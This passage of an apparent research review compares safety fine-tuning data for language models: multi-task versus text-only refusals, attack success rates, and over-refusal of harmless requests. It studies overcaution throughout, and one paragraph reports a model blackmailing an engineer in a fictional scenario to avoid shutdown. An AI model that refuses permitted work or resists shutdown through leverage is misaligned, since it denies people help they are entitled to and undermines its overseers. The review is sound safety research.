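The case-conversion column almost certainly shows results on malicious documents, although the paper's caption describes the whole table as results on harmless ones. On harmless documents, a fall from 75% to 30% would be a serious loss, but the text treats it as an improvement in defense. According to the text, single-task training also blocks only about 30% of malicious documents in case conversion and works less well with 2,000 refusals than with 500. Both findings fit this column if the documents are malicious.

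On that reading, the Llama 2 results are good evidence against dilution. With 100 refusals in case conversion, the ASR on that task is 90%. Adding 400 more in case conversion lowers it to 75%, but adding 400 split among the other four tasks lowers it to 30%. With 100 test documents, that gap of 45 percentage points is far too large to be sampling error. Fu and colleagues report that mixing helped in nearly all of the tasks. Llama 2 also still summarized harmless news almost as often as before.

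With 500 refusals, by contrast, mixing lowered the rate at which Llama 1 processed malicious documents by 54 points and harmless news by 53. The mixed model summarized only 29% of the news articles, so its low attack success rate is weak evidence that it could recognize a malicious document. The two rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to properly calculate how well the model separated harmful from harmless documents. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a similar problem in the newer Qwen3-8B. Training it to refuse requests for political persuasion also reduced harmful answers in other domains, but without tests on harmless requests, the improvement could not be distinguished from a general rise in refusals.

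Llama 1 may have refused so much because of what was in its training data. The harmless examples were Alpaca instructions, which are mostly short, so nearly every long document in training was paired with a refusal. A model could lower its loss by refusing whenever a task instruction came with a long text, and mixed training would have taught it to do this for five kinds of instruction instead of one. Llama 1 with mixed training still processed 83% of harmless documents from a safety dataset, which suggests that it reacted to something particular about news articles, possibly their length.

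*AgentAlign* (2025), which trains tool-using models on paired harmful and harmless requests, offers some support for this explanation. Removing the harmless tool requests from its training data cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on harmless tasks from 64.2% to around 35%. Removing general data from other sources had only a minor effect on task scores and moderately raised both correct and false refusals. Harmless examples in the same form as the harmful ones therefore seem to matter more than a large amount of general data. Fu and colleagues had 20,000 general examples but few, if any, harmless ones in the same form as their harmful examples.

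### Text-only and multi-task safety data

In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) asked which safety data a company should mix in when it fine-tunes a safe model for one task. A version of the study appeared in January 2025 as *Multitask-Bench*. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B on 205 harmful prompts, divided almost equally among text generation, code generation, translation and classification. The translation prompts include abusive French tweets, and the classification prompts include multiple-choice questions that invite the model to endorse a stereotype. GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered, and its judgments matched the majority view of three human annotators on 92% to 97% of responses.

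Before fine-tuning, all three models refused every harmful text-generation prompt, but GPT-4o-mini answered 92% of the harmful translation prompts and Llama answered 80% of the harmful classification prompts. Jan and colleagues then fine-tuned four versions of each model, one per task, on 1,000 harmless examples from that task. They repeated this with 20% safety data added, once from an existing text-only set and once from MultiTaskBench, their own set of 2,020 prompts covering all four tasks. The three right-hand columns of the table show the average ASR across the four fine-tuned versions, calculated from the published rates.

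| Model | Task of the harmful requests | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | Plus text-only safety data | Plus multi-task safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 12.0% | 18.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Translation | 91.8% | 92.9% | 52.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Classification | 51.8% | 63.4% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Code | 8.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Translation | 14.3% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
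| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Classification | 23.2% | 42.5% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 39.2% | 46.6% | 18.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translation | 29.4% | 77.4% | 52.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classification | 80.4% | 84.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |

Text-only safety data carried over well to code but only partly to translation and classification. Nawal and colleagues found the same uneven transfer when they trained on text refusals and tested tool use. Multi-task data did better in every row. The hardest case was Llama fine-tuned on translation, which answered 98% of harmful translation prompts. Text-only safety data left that figure at 98%, while multi-task data cut it to 35%.

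The damage depended heavily on the fine-tuning task, which the averages don't show. Code data did the most damage to Llama, raising its ASR from 39% to 90% in code and from 29% to 100% in translation. In text generation the ASR rose only to 4%, so a developer who checked refusal with ordinary text prompts would have missed nearly all of the loss. Three of the four fine-tunes without safety data left Llama's ASR in text generation at zero, so the experiment can show little about whether moving safety examples out of text weakens refusal in chat.

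A larger study of how harmless fine-tuning affects refusal, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), found that the effect depends heavily on the type of dataset. Alpaca, the source of Fu and colleagues' harmless examples, weakened refusal in all 21 of its runs with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, did so in 15. Data for a single narrow task mostly changed harmful compliance by only a few points. Jan and colleagues' translation data, which is also narrow, lowered Llama's ASR in code from 39% to 25.5% but more than tripled it in translation. Narrow data may weaken refusal mainly within its own task type, where a general safety test would not detect it.

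### The cost in harmless requests

Jan and colleagues also measured the share of harmless prompts each model answered, using prompts from the same source as the task data. Adding multi-task safety data made almost no difference to this share for Llama and lowered it by at most 4 points for GPT-4o-mini. For Gemini, it fell from 94.6% to 82.7% in the version trained on summarization and from 95.2% to 82.8% in the version trained on translation. Before the safety data was added, those two versions had an ASR of only 6% to 8% in translation, so in that task the drop in harmless prompts answered was larger than the rise in harmful prompts refused.

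Another run trained one version of Llama on all four tasks with a 5% sample of MultiTaskBench, which is closer to how developers train general-purpose models. The ASR was 0% in text generation, 10% in code, 8% in translation and 25.5% in classification. The model answered all harmless prompts in three tasks but only 78% of those in translation. On a second, more varied set of harmless prompts, it answered 93% of those in translation and 82% of those in classification. Jan and colleagues describe false refusals on the second set as low, although the model refused nearly one in five classification prompts. There was no matching run with text-only safety data, so we don't know how much task variety contributed to these results.

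These harmless prompts were also easy. A harder test would include offensive text that someone has good reason to translate, such as abusive messages reported to a moderator. Some of the "harmful" translation prompts might fit that description. If so, part of the measured safety gain would be over-refusal.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) found a similar trade-off on a smaller scale after mixing five copies of 47 refusals into fine-tuning on summarization. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers to Korean prompts fell by 5.6 points and the standard score for summary quality did not drop, but the model refused more harmless requests. The 47 refusals came from the same benchmark as the test, a weakness that Jan and colleagues' experiment shares in a milder form.

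### Other explanations for the multi-task gain

The training prompts in MultiTaskBench have the same formats as the test prompts. The text-only set contains no harmful translations or multiple-choice questions, so the comparison shows that safety data works better when it covers the tested tasks. Eiras et al. (2025), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, likewise found that safety data restores refusal more effectively when it mimics the format of the user's task data. Testing whether variety helps with tasks that the data does *not* cover would require a version of MultiTaskBench without, say, translation.

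The two safety sets also differ in where their content came from. The text-only examples come from one earlier project. For MultiTaskBench, Jan and colleagues drew on several safety benchmarks and a collection of toxic comments, and used models without safety training to write some of the prompts. A model trained on the MultiTaskBench examples might therefore have refused abusive tweets more often because it had seen more abusive language, regardless of the task. The two sets may also have differed in size. The paper gives a count of 200 for the text-only sample but none for the other, which would be about 400 if it were 20% of MultiTaskBench's 2,020 prompts.

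The test prompts also differ in content from task to task. The text generation prompts follow a list of prohibited uses, the code prompts request malware and phishing tools, and others come from datasets of hate speech and social bias. GPT-4o-mini's jump from 0% in text generation to 92% in translation could reflect more lenient treatment of offensive language as much as a weakness in translation. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model the same documents in every task.

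With 49 translation prompts, a single answer moves the ASR by two points. (Llama's starting rate of 29.4% is not a possible share of 49, so the number of scored prompts must have varied slightly.) Variation between training runs is a larger concern. Jan and colleagues measured the overall ASR three times for two of their fine-tuned models and got 14.6% to 18.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.4% to 5.4% for Gemini. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*, runs that differed only in their random seed were typically 5 points apart and as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after trivial changes to the training set-up. The fall from 98% to 35% far exceeds this variation, but GPT-4o-mini's improvement from 10.7% to 8.9% in classification after code training is well within it.

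### More tasks or better ones?

Siboni and Rostami showed why experiments like these two cannot support the conclusion that more task types are better. Their argument is algebraic, so it applies to refusal as much as to the ordinary tasks they studied.

They generated eight types of question from the same 110 neuroscience papers and fine-tuned six models in a total of 751 runs, some of them on a second corpus of medical abstracts. Each run in the main design trained on some of these types, the sources, and left out the target, the type on which they would score the model. They then fitted a regression for each target T:

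y_T(M) = μ_T + Σ_S β_{S→T} z_S + ε

Here y_T(M) is accuracy on target T after training on the set of sources M, and z_S is 1 if M includes source S and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β_{S→T} estimates how much including S changes accuracy on T, μ_T is a constant, and ε is the error. The transfer map is the table of these coefficients for every pair of tasks, minus the average source's effect, so each entry estimates how accuracy on T changes when S replaces an average source.

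Adding a term γd, where d is the number of sources in the mixture, cannot show whether the number of sources has an effect of its own, because d is the sum of all the z_S. Adding any constant c to every β and subtracting it from γ leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data can determine γ. For example, suppose three sources change the target's accuracy by +6, +3 and −3 points. Effects of +4, +1 and −5, plus 2 points for each source included, predict the same accuracy for every mixture.

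By the lemma, if every source appears equally often in mixtures of each size, the slope of a regression of accuracy on the number of sources equals the average effect of a source, which is +2 points in the example. A developer who included every source because the slope was positive would lose 3 points by adding the last source. Also by the lemma, allowing the sources to interact does not remove the problem, because the interaction terms can absorb an effect of mixture size in the same way.

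In Qwen3-32B, which sources were used explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on unseen mixtures, while the number of sources explained 11%. Training on all seven other task types raised accuracy on multi-step questions only from 20% to 22%. A mixture that left out three of them, including the most harmful one (critiques of research methods), raised it to 34%. The map predicted the effect of such changes with an average error of 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 points when assuming the mixture makes no difference. Choosing sources for one target lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 2.4 points compared with training on everything.

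### What the lemma means for the safety experiments

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, mixing replaced 400 of 500 case-conversion refusals with refusals from four other tasks. For Llama 2, case conversion was one of the least useful tasks for refusal training. Training on 500 case-conversion refusals left the attack success rate (ASR) at 75% in case conversion and 59.5% in the other tasks. Training on 500 summarization refusals left an average ASR of 38% in the other four tasks, including case conversion. The mixed model's ASR was 30%, not far below that average. Most of the gain from mixing could have come from replacing less useful examples with more useful ones, and putting all 500 refusals in summarization might have worked nearly as well.

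This cannot be settled from the published averages, because they do not show how the model trained on summarization did in case conversion alone. Testing mixtures of two, three or four tasks would help, but Fu and colleagues tested only one task or all five in equal parts. They note that different tasks may need different numbers of refusals. Encouragingly, every training task produced a far lower ASR in the other tasks with 500 refusals than with 10. Siboni and Rostami found sources that actually harmed a target, but a poorly chosen source of refusals seems mainly to use up examples that would help more elsewhere.

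Jan and colleagues' comparison is even less informative about variety. Every harmful request in their test belonged to a task that MultiTaskBench covers. The 63-point improvement for translation-tuned Llama might come entirely from the harmful translations in the safety data, or it might depend on the code and classification examples as well. If the harmful translations alone produced the improvement, safety data should be concentrated on the tasks where refusal is weakest, and an even spread would waste some of the examples.

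In both studies, as in Siboni and Rostami's, the number of examples per task changes along with the choice of tasks. With safety data, spreading could dilute refusal if a task is left with fewer refusals than some minimum. Alternatively, a task's later refusals may add little because the model has already learned from the earlier ones. Fu and colleagues' results for Llama 2 favor the second possibility at 100 refusals per task. With two refusals per task, the mixed models of both generations processed every malicious document in case conversion, but single-task models with ten refusals still processed 99%.

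### Evidence from newer models

The closest recent parallel to spreading safety data over tasks is spreading it over languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) compared its full method, which trains on a range of languages, with a version trained only on languages that have plenty of data. The narrower version did consistently worse on two benchmarks in both models tested. Safety learned in those languages did not reliably transfer to others unless the training data covered them too. Languages are not task types, and this comparison again tests coverage rather than variety, but like the 2024 results, it favors direct examples over reliance on transfer.

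Developers have meanwhile begun to mix task types routinely. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. Most of the training environments cover one category of task, but the safety environment is deliberately mixed. Most of its tasks are single-turn requests, and the rest are longer conversations, jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusal) and tool-use tasks with dangerous commands or hidden malicious instructions. The environment has five harmful tasks for every harmless one and a fixed weight of 5% in the overall mixture.

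An automated judge rewards answering a harmless request and refusing or redirecting a harmful one. The judge receives the earlier turns in a conversation, the intent behind the disguised prompt in a jailbreak, and the unsafe action in a tool-use task. One rule can therefore cover every format without treating the format itself as a sign of harm. Reflection also removed tasks that the model already handled reliably after supervised fine-tuning, so the mix of tasks partly depends on where refusal was still failing.

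Refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms during this stage, and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Reflection then used distillation to combine this safety-trained model with a separate one trained for coding and reasoning. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%, partly reversing the earlier changes. If these changes compound, both measures ended within 4% of their levels after supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over turns and categories of harm, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

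None of this shows that mixing the task types helped. Reflection reports no safety training run with a chat-only environment, and none that removes one type of task at a time. The fall in compliance during reinforcement learning could come from the task mix, the ratio of five harmful tasks to one harmless, or the choice of difficult cases. The report does include one controlled comparison, between two model sizes given the same data and training. Going from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, while performance on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. As with Llama 1 and Llama 2, the same safety data produced much more over-refusal in one model than in the other, so a task mix that suits a large model may be a poor choice for a small one.

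Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) comes nearer to an ablation, although it measures a different behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues report that nearly all of the environments for harmlessness training at the time of Claude 4 were chats without tools. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts but left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were of no use for answering them. This substantially reduced agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, such as blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Since the requests stayed the same, new harmful content cannot explain the improvement. Part of the benefit of spreading safety data may come from varying the setting of familiar requests, which takes far less work than writing harmful examples for every task.

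Other results from the same work suggest that safety data can be matched too closely to a test. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts that resembled the blackmail scenarios, all showing good behavior, lowered the rate of misalignment only from 22% to 15%. Training on better-written responses to such scenarios lowered it to about 1%, but required some 85 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The chats also led to better scores on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior, which suggests that well-reasoned chat examples can sometimes improve behavior on another type of task more than examples written in that task's format.

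## How much safety data is needed, of what kind, and at what cost in refused harmless requests?

A few hundred safety examples can teach a small model to refuse most plainly harmful requests, even when they make up only 1% to 5% of its fine-tuning data. Adding more examples improves safety less and less, and makes the model refuse more harmless requests. The wording of the refusals can also affect over-refusal more than an eightfold change in their number. Some widely used safety data has made models less safe.

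### The first few hundred examples

The best-known estimate comes from Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. They used GPT-3.5 to write safe responses, mostly refusals, and to turn the questions into instructions. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned Llama 1 and Falcon models on the mixture.

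Without safety data, the 7-billion-parameter Llama gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture, which is the source of the common rule of thumb of about 3%. Even with 2,000 safety examples, accuracy on three standard benchmarks of general ability stayed within 0.4 points of the accuracy without any. Bianchi and colleagues note that Meta's researchers had reported something similar for Llama 2, where safety data did little to reduce helpfulness as long as there was enough helpfulness data.

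In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured the curve at finer intervals, using Llama 2 7B, 20,000 Alpaca examples and the same safety data. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the share of disguised harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench that got an unsafe response. The right-hand column shows the effect of using only refusals of harmful requests, drawn evenly from every category of harm.

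| Safety examples | Share of mixture | ASR, random choice | ASR, refusals balanced by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

When examples were chosen at random, increasing their number from 50 to 250 lowered the ASR by 36 points, and increasing it from 250 to 1,000 lowered it by only 7 more. Careful selection helped most when examples were scarce. The ASR was about 7 points lower than with random selection at 100 and 150 examples, but less than 1 point lower at 500 and above.

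According to the paper's abstract, selecting examples reduced harmfulness by up to 41% with 0.05% additional data. That would be 10 examples, but the smallest number tested was 50. The 41% matches a run with 100 examples, or 0.5%, in which the average harmfulness score fell from 2.37 to 1.39 on a scale of 0 to 4. That result was also lucky, since the same selection method scored slightly worse with 150 examples. Choosing 100 examples at random reduced harmfulness by 22%.

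The minimum number of refusals seems to apply to related tasks together rather than to each one separately. Fu and colleagues got better refusal in case conversion by splitting 500 refusals among five text tasks. If task types shared nothing, splitting 250 refusals among five of them would dilute the data to 50 each, too few to do much.

It is less clear whether the number of safety examples or their share of the training data matters. Both studies kept the general data at 20,000 examples, so the number and share rose together, and Pham and colleagues caution that the effect may differ with a much larger or smaller base. A developer with 10 million examples can't tell from this work whether to add 500 safety examples or 250,000. Reflection, a large developer, fixed the safety environment at 5% of the reinforcement learning mixture for its Beam model, but this doesn't show how a different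 share would have performed.

### The cost in harmless requests

When Bianchi and colleagues used 2,000 safety examples, more than half of the responses to 50 harmless prompts were overly cautious. The prompts came from an early version of XSTest and included questions such as where to shoot a photo. Pham and colleagues also saw refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rise as they added safety data. Errors in the data may cause some of this. In one example, the response to a request to research Kentucky's laws on store robberies is a warning that robbery is illegal.

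Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, varied the share of safety data from 0% to 100%. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples per run from Tülu 3, an open collection of fine-tuning data. Safety examples replaced general ones, so the total stayed fixed.

| Safety share | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
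| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 40% | 84% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 100% | 97% |

The largest single rise in refusals of harmless prompts, 11 points, came from the first 10% of safety data. The levels are hard to believe, because a model fine-tuned without safety examples should be unlikely to refuse 63% of harmless prompts. Either the starting model already refused many harmless prompts, or the scoring counted other failures as refusals. The upward trend is better evidence than any one figure, but without the matching attack success rates, it can't show how much safety improved as refusals rose.

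### Refusal triggers

The process that makes safety training work also causes over-refusal. A harmful request contains many features besides its harmful purpose, such as the word "kill", the phrase "how do I", a role-play opening, or a long document after a short instruction. If these features appear in training mainly alongside refusals, the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever they appear. These features are called refusal triggers, and many are harmless in themselves.

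The first-order rule describes this in terms of gradients. Let r(x) be the log-probability that the model refuses request x. Training on a refusal of a harmful request h moves the parameters by η∇r(h), so the change for a harmless request b is

r(b) after the step − r(b) before ≈ η⟨∇r(b), ∇r(h)⟩

If the model processes the two requests in similar ways, the inner product is positive and refusal of b rises too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) provides evidence for this account. Refusal rates for toxic and merely toxic-looking prompts rose and fell together during safety training, and the paper traces over-refusal to the similarity between the gradients of the two kinds of prompts.

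The formula also explains why over-refusal is hard to separate from useful transfer. A developer who trains refusals in chat and hopes they carry over to coding is relying on a positive inner product between harmful requests in chat and harmful requests in code. Over-refusal comes from a positive inner product between harmful and harmless requests. Training that spreads refusal more widely without also teaching the model which requests to refuse is likely to increase both useful transfer and over-refusal.

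The natural correction is to train on a helpful answer to b. This lowers r(b), but because the inner product is the same in either order, it also tends to lower r(h). Training on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones should therefore reduce over-refusal but also make the model somewhat less safe, unless it learns a feature that distinguishes them.

### Stock phrases and reasons

Safety data often follows very different requests with nearly the same words, which may make it easier for the model to rely on such cues. Liu and colleagues measured the variety of answers in several datasets as the share of two-word sequences that were distinct. The figure was 20.5% for general answers, 10.3% for the safety answers in Tülu 3 and 4.8% for those in WildJailbreak, a large collection of disguised harmful and harmless prompts.

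To find out which part of a refusal matters, Kim and Kim (2026) divided refusals in *Refuse without Refusal* into a stock statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They used data from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, where 89% of the safety responses contain both parts. After rewriting the responses, they fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that sound harmful that each model refused, calculated from the published compliance rates.

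| Model | Safety examples | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,048 | 82% | 66% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 256 | 45% | 48% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 2,048 | 57% | 52% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 256 | 46% | 52% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2,048 | 61% | 57% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 58% | 53% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,048 | 81% | 63% | 44% |

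At 256 examples, removing the refusal statement from the usual two-part refusal and keeping only the rationale cut over-refusal by 20 to 25 points. Using eight times as many two-part refusals raised over-refusal by only 4 to 10 points. Adding more rationale-only examples still raised over-refusal by 9 to 15 points in three of the four models, but not in Llama, where it stayed flat.

The extra data also improved safety very little. With 256 examples, the models already complied with at most 6% of the prompts in each of two sets of direct harmful requests, whichever type of refusal they had learned. Training on rationales alone was slightly riskier at some dataset sizes, and with 512 examples Mistral complied with 12% of one set. On four harder benchmarks, which include jailbreaks, models trained on rationales did about as well as those trained on both parts.

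Kim and Kim also tested a harmless fixed opening by putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale in the safety data. This brought back 20 of the 25 points of over-refusal that removing the stock statement had eliminated in Llama, all 24 in Mistral and 13 of 20 in Gemma, but only 6 of 24 in Qwen. The results suggest that over-refusal comes less from refusing language than from a fixed opening that appears only in safety examples, which probably lets the model decide from surface cues at the first word whether it is in a safety example. Replacing the single stock statement with 15 different ones lowered Llama's over-refusal from 60% to 45%, still above the 35% it reached with rationales alone.

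They also tested whether models learn to associate the refusal statement with particular words. In five versions of the data, only responses to requests containing one chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot", began with a refusal statement. Mistral trained on the "steal" version answered 40% of harmless prompts containing that word, compared with 68% after training without any statements. The drop wasn't always specific to the chosen word. Llama's compliance on prompts about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement was paired with a different word, and to 36% when it was paired with "money".

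Rationales that named the harmful act caused less over-refusal than generic ones. Llama's over-refusal rate was 25% with specific rationales and 37% with generic ones, though compliance with harmful requests was 1 to 3 points higher with the specific ones. A rationale such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" gives the model something to connect with the request, whereas "this kind of behavior is illegal" fits almost any request. For data that covers many task types, this suggests explaining what is wrong with the particular document or program instead of using the same refusal in every format.

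All of these models were more cautious than a commercial model needs to be. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B refused only 17% of the same harmless prompts and complied with 4% to 7% of the harmful ones. Small experiments are useful for comparing types of data, but their over-refusal rates poorly predict those of a model trained with a full pipeline.

### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

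Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how much harmless contrast examples reduce safety. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, most of them long role-plays, and had the target model answer each one 64 times. A prompt's hardness was the share of answers that at least two of three automatic judges labeled harmful. They trained the model on prompts that had drawn both harmful and safe answers, using one of its own safe answers to each prompt as the target.

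They then fine-tuned the model on half of these prompts, either the hardest half or a random half. In the mixed runs, they alternated harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar style. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column gives d′, which measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. Here, every harmful prompt that didn't get a harmful answer counts as a refusal.

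| Safety training | ASR | Harmless look-alikes refused | Ordinary harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 1.96 |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.05 |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 1.07 |
| Hardest half, plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 1.66 |
| Random half, plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.94 |

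Adding the harmless prompts raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 3.0 points for the hardest half and 4.8 points for the random half. It also cut refusals from 74–84% to 30–51% across two sets of harmless look-alikes. For most purposes, that reduction is worth the higher ASR. A model trained only on ordinary harmless prompts refused 32% of look-alikes, so the extreme over-refusal came from the harmful examples, not from fine-tuning itself.

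But no version separated harmful from harmless requests better than the original model did. Training on harmful prompts alone nearly halved d′, which measures this separation, and adding harmless prompts to the random half only restored it. The remaining fall in the attack success rate (ASR), from 11.5% to 7.9%, is about what the original model would have achieved by refusing more requests of every kind. On a second benchmark, WildGuardMix, this mixture had a higher ASR than the original model (4.4% instead of 3.2%) and refused twice as many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, d′ fell from 1.9 to 1.0 with harmful prompts alone and recovered only to 1.4 with the mixture.

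Choosing the hardest prompts has a similar drawback. In the mixed runs on the 8B model, it lowered the ASR by 2.8 points compared with choosing a random half, but raised refusals of harmless look-alikes by 19 points. Judged by the ASR alone, a selection method could look like an improvement when it has mostly made the model more cautious.

Both models had already had extensive safety training, so they had less room to improve than a base model. Other contrast data has worked better. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on its dataset substantially cut unnecessary refusals without compromising overall safety. In multi-task safety data, the harmless examples may also need to share the format of the harmful ones, as *AgentAlign* suggested for tool use.

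### Safety data that made models less safe

*DataRx* tested how well safety data protects a chat model during fine-tuning on a user's own task. The seven tasks were two kinds of mathematics problems, sentence completion, commonsense reasoning, medical questions, programming, and translation between English and Chinese. The training data had one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from one of two public collections, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table gives the ASR averaged over the tasks.

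| Model | Task data only | Random BeaverTails | Selected BeaverTails | Random Aegis | Selected Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Adding 1% of randomly chosen BeaverTails data almost tripled Llama's attack success rate (ASR). Raising the share during fine-tuning on mathematics made safety worse still. A small amount of Aegis data helped a great deal, but adding more sometimes raised the ASR again. The researchers suggest that BeaverTails contains noisy examples, and that a narrow selection from Aegis may make the model overfit to particular risks. Better safety generally came with more refusals of harmless requests.

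BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labeled for harm, is probably noisy because its answers include unsafe ones and safe ones that don't refuse. Pham and colleagues rewrote the unsafe answers as refusals and found that these gave a consistently lower ASR than a random choice of the answers already labeled safe. A safety dataset's responses may therefore be poor even when its harmful prompts are good.

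The selection method in *DataRx* looks for what the model has yet to learn. It computes a refusal score R for a request and response by comparing the model's activations with those for 100 known refusals and 100 known harmful answers. The value of a safety example is then

R(request, reference refusal) − R(request, the model's own answer)

The method keeps only refusals of harmful requests, then chooses the examples with the largest differences. A large difference means that the reference response refuses and the model currently doesn't.

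That filter probably accounts for much of the improvement. Pham and colleagues' earlier method, which balances refusals by category of harm, also uses only refusals, and it cut Llama's attack success rate with BeaverTails from 59.2% to 27.9%. With Aegis, this simpler method came within 3 points of the new one in all three models. A developer should therefore check that the safety responses are refusals before building a more elaborate way to rank them.

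The effect of safety data also depends strongly on the user's task, which the averages hide. Random Aegis data lowered Mistral's ASR from 90.3% to 27.9% after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, but only from 81.9% to 80.7% after programming and from 67.5% to 66.7% after translation. In Llama, too, it helped much less with programming and translation than with most other tasks. In Qwen, it worked well for programming but did not help with translation. One possible reason is that refusals are short, so when they make up 1% of the examples alongside long programs or documents, they may supply far less than 1% of the training signal.

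### Matching safety data to the task

Another explanation for these failures is that the safety data didn't look like the task. Even within chat, Bianchi and colleagues found that training on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected less well against harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than training on instructions did. An equal mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone, so dividing the examples between formats did not noticeably weaken refusal. This agrees with the results of spreading refusals over tasks.

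In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras et al. rewrote safety data in the style of the user's task. *DataRx* tested this approach as a baseline. With Aegis data, rewriting lowered the average attack success rate from 7.5% to 6.1% in Llama, from 13.8% to 9.6% in Qwen and from 37.8% to 30.1% in Mistral. The gains were much larger with BeaverTails, but rewriting may also have cleaned up bad responses in that dataset.

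Rewriting the examples helped least on translation and programming, the tasks where the original data had failed. For translation, the attack success rate fell by no more than about 2 points in any model. For programming, it barely changed in Llama but rose by 3 points in Mistral and from 3.2% to 18.6% in Qwen. Either the rewritten examples weren't close enough to real programming and translation tasks, or a difference in format wasn't the main reason the original data failed.

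Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) appear to recommend the opposite in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They studied which safety data best keeps a model safe when somebody later fine-tunes it. They trained Llama 2 base models on 52,000 general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, which were either the most similar to the later task, the least similar, or randomly selected. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between a model's activations at the last token of each example. The later tasks included general instructions from Alpaca and dialogue summarization from SAMSum.

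The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer after the later fine-tuning, for the 7-billion-parameter model with 5,000 safety examples. In half of the rows, the later fine-tuning also included 3% safety data.

| Later task | Safety data during later training | Most similar beforehand | Random | Least similar beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
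| Alpaca | 3% | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| SAMSum | None | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| SAMSum | 3% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

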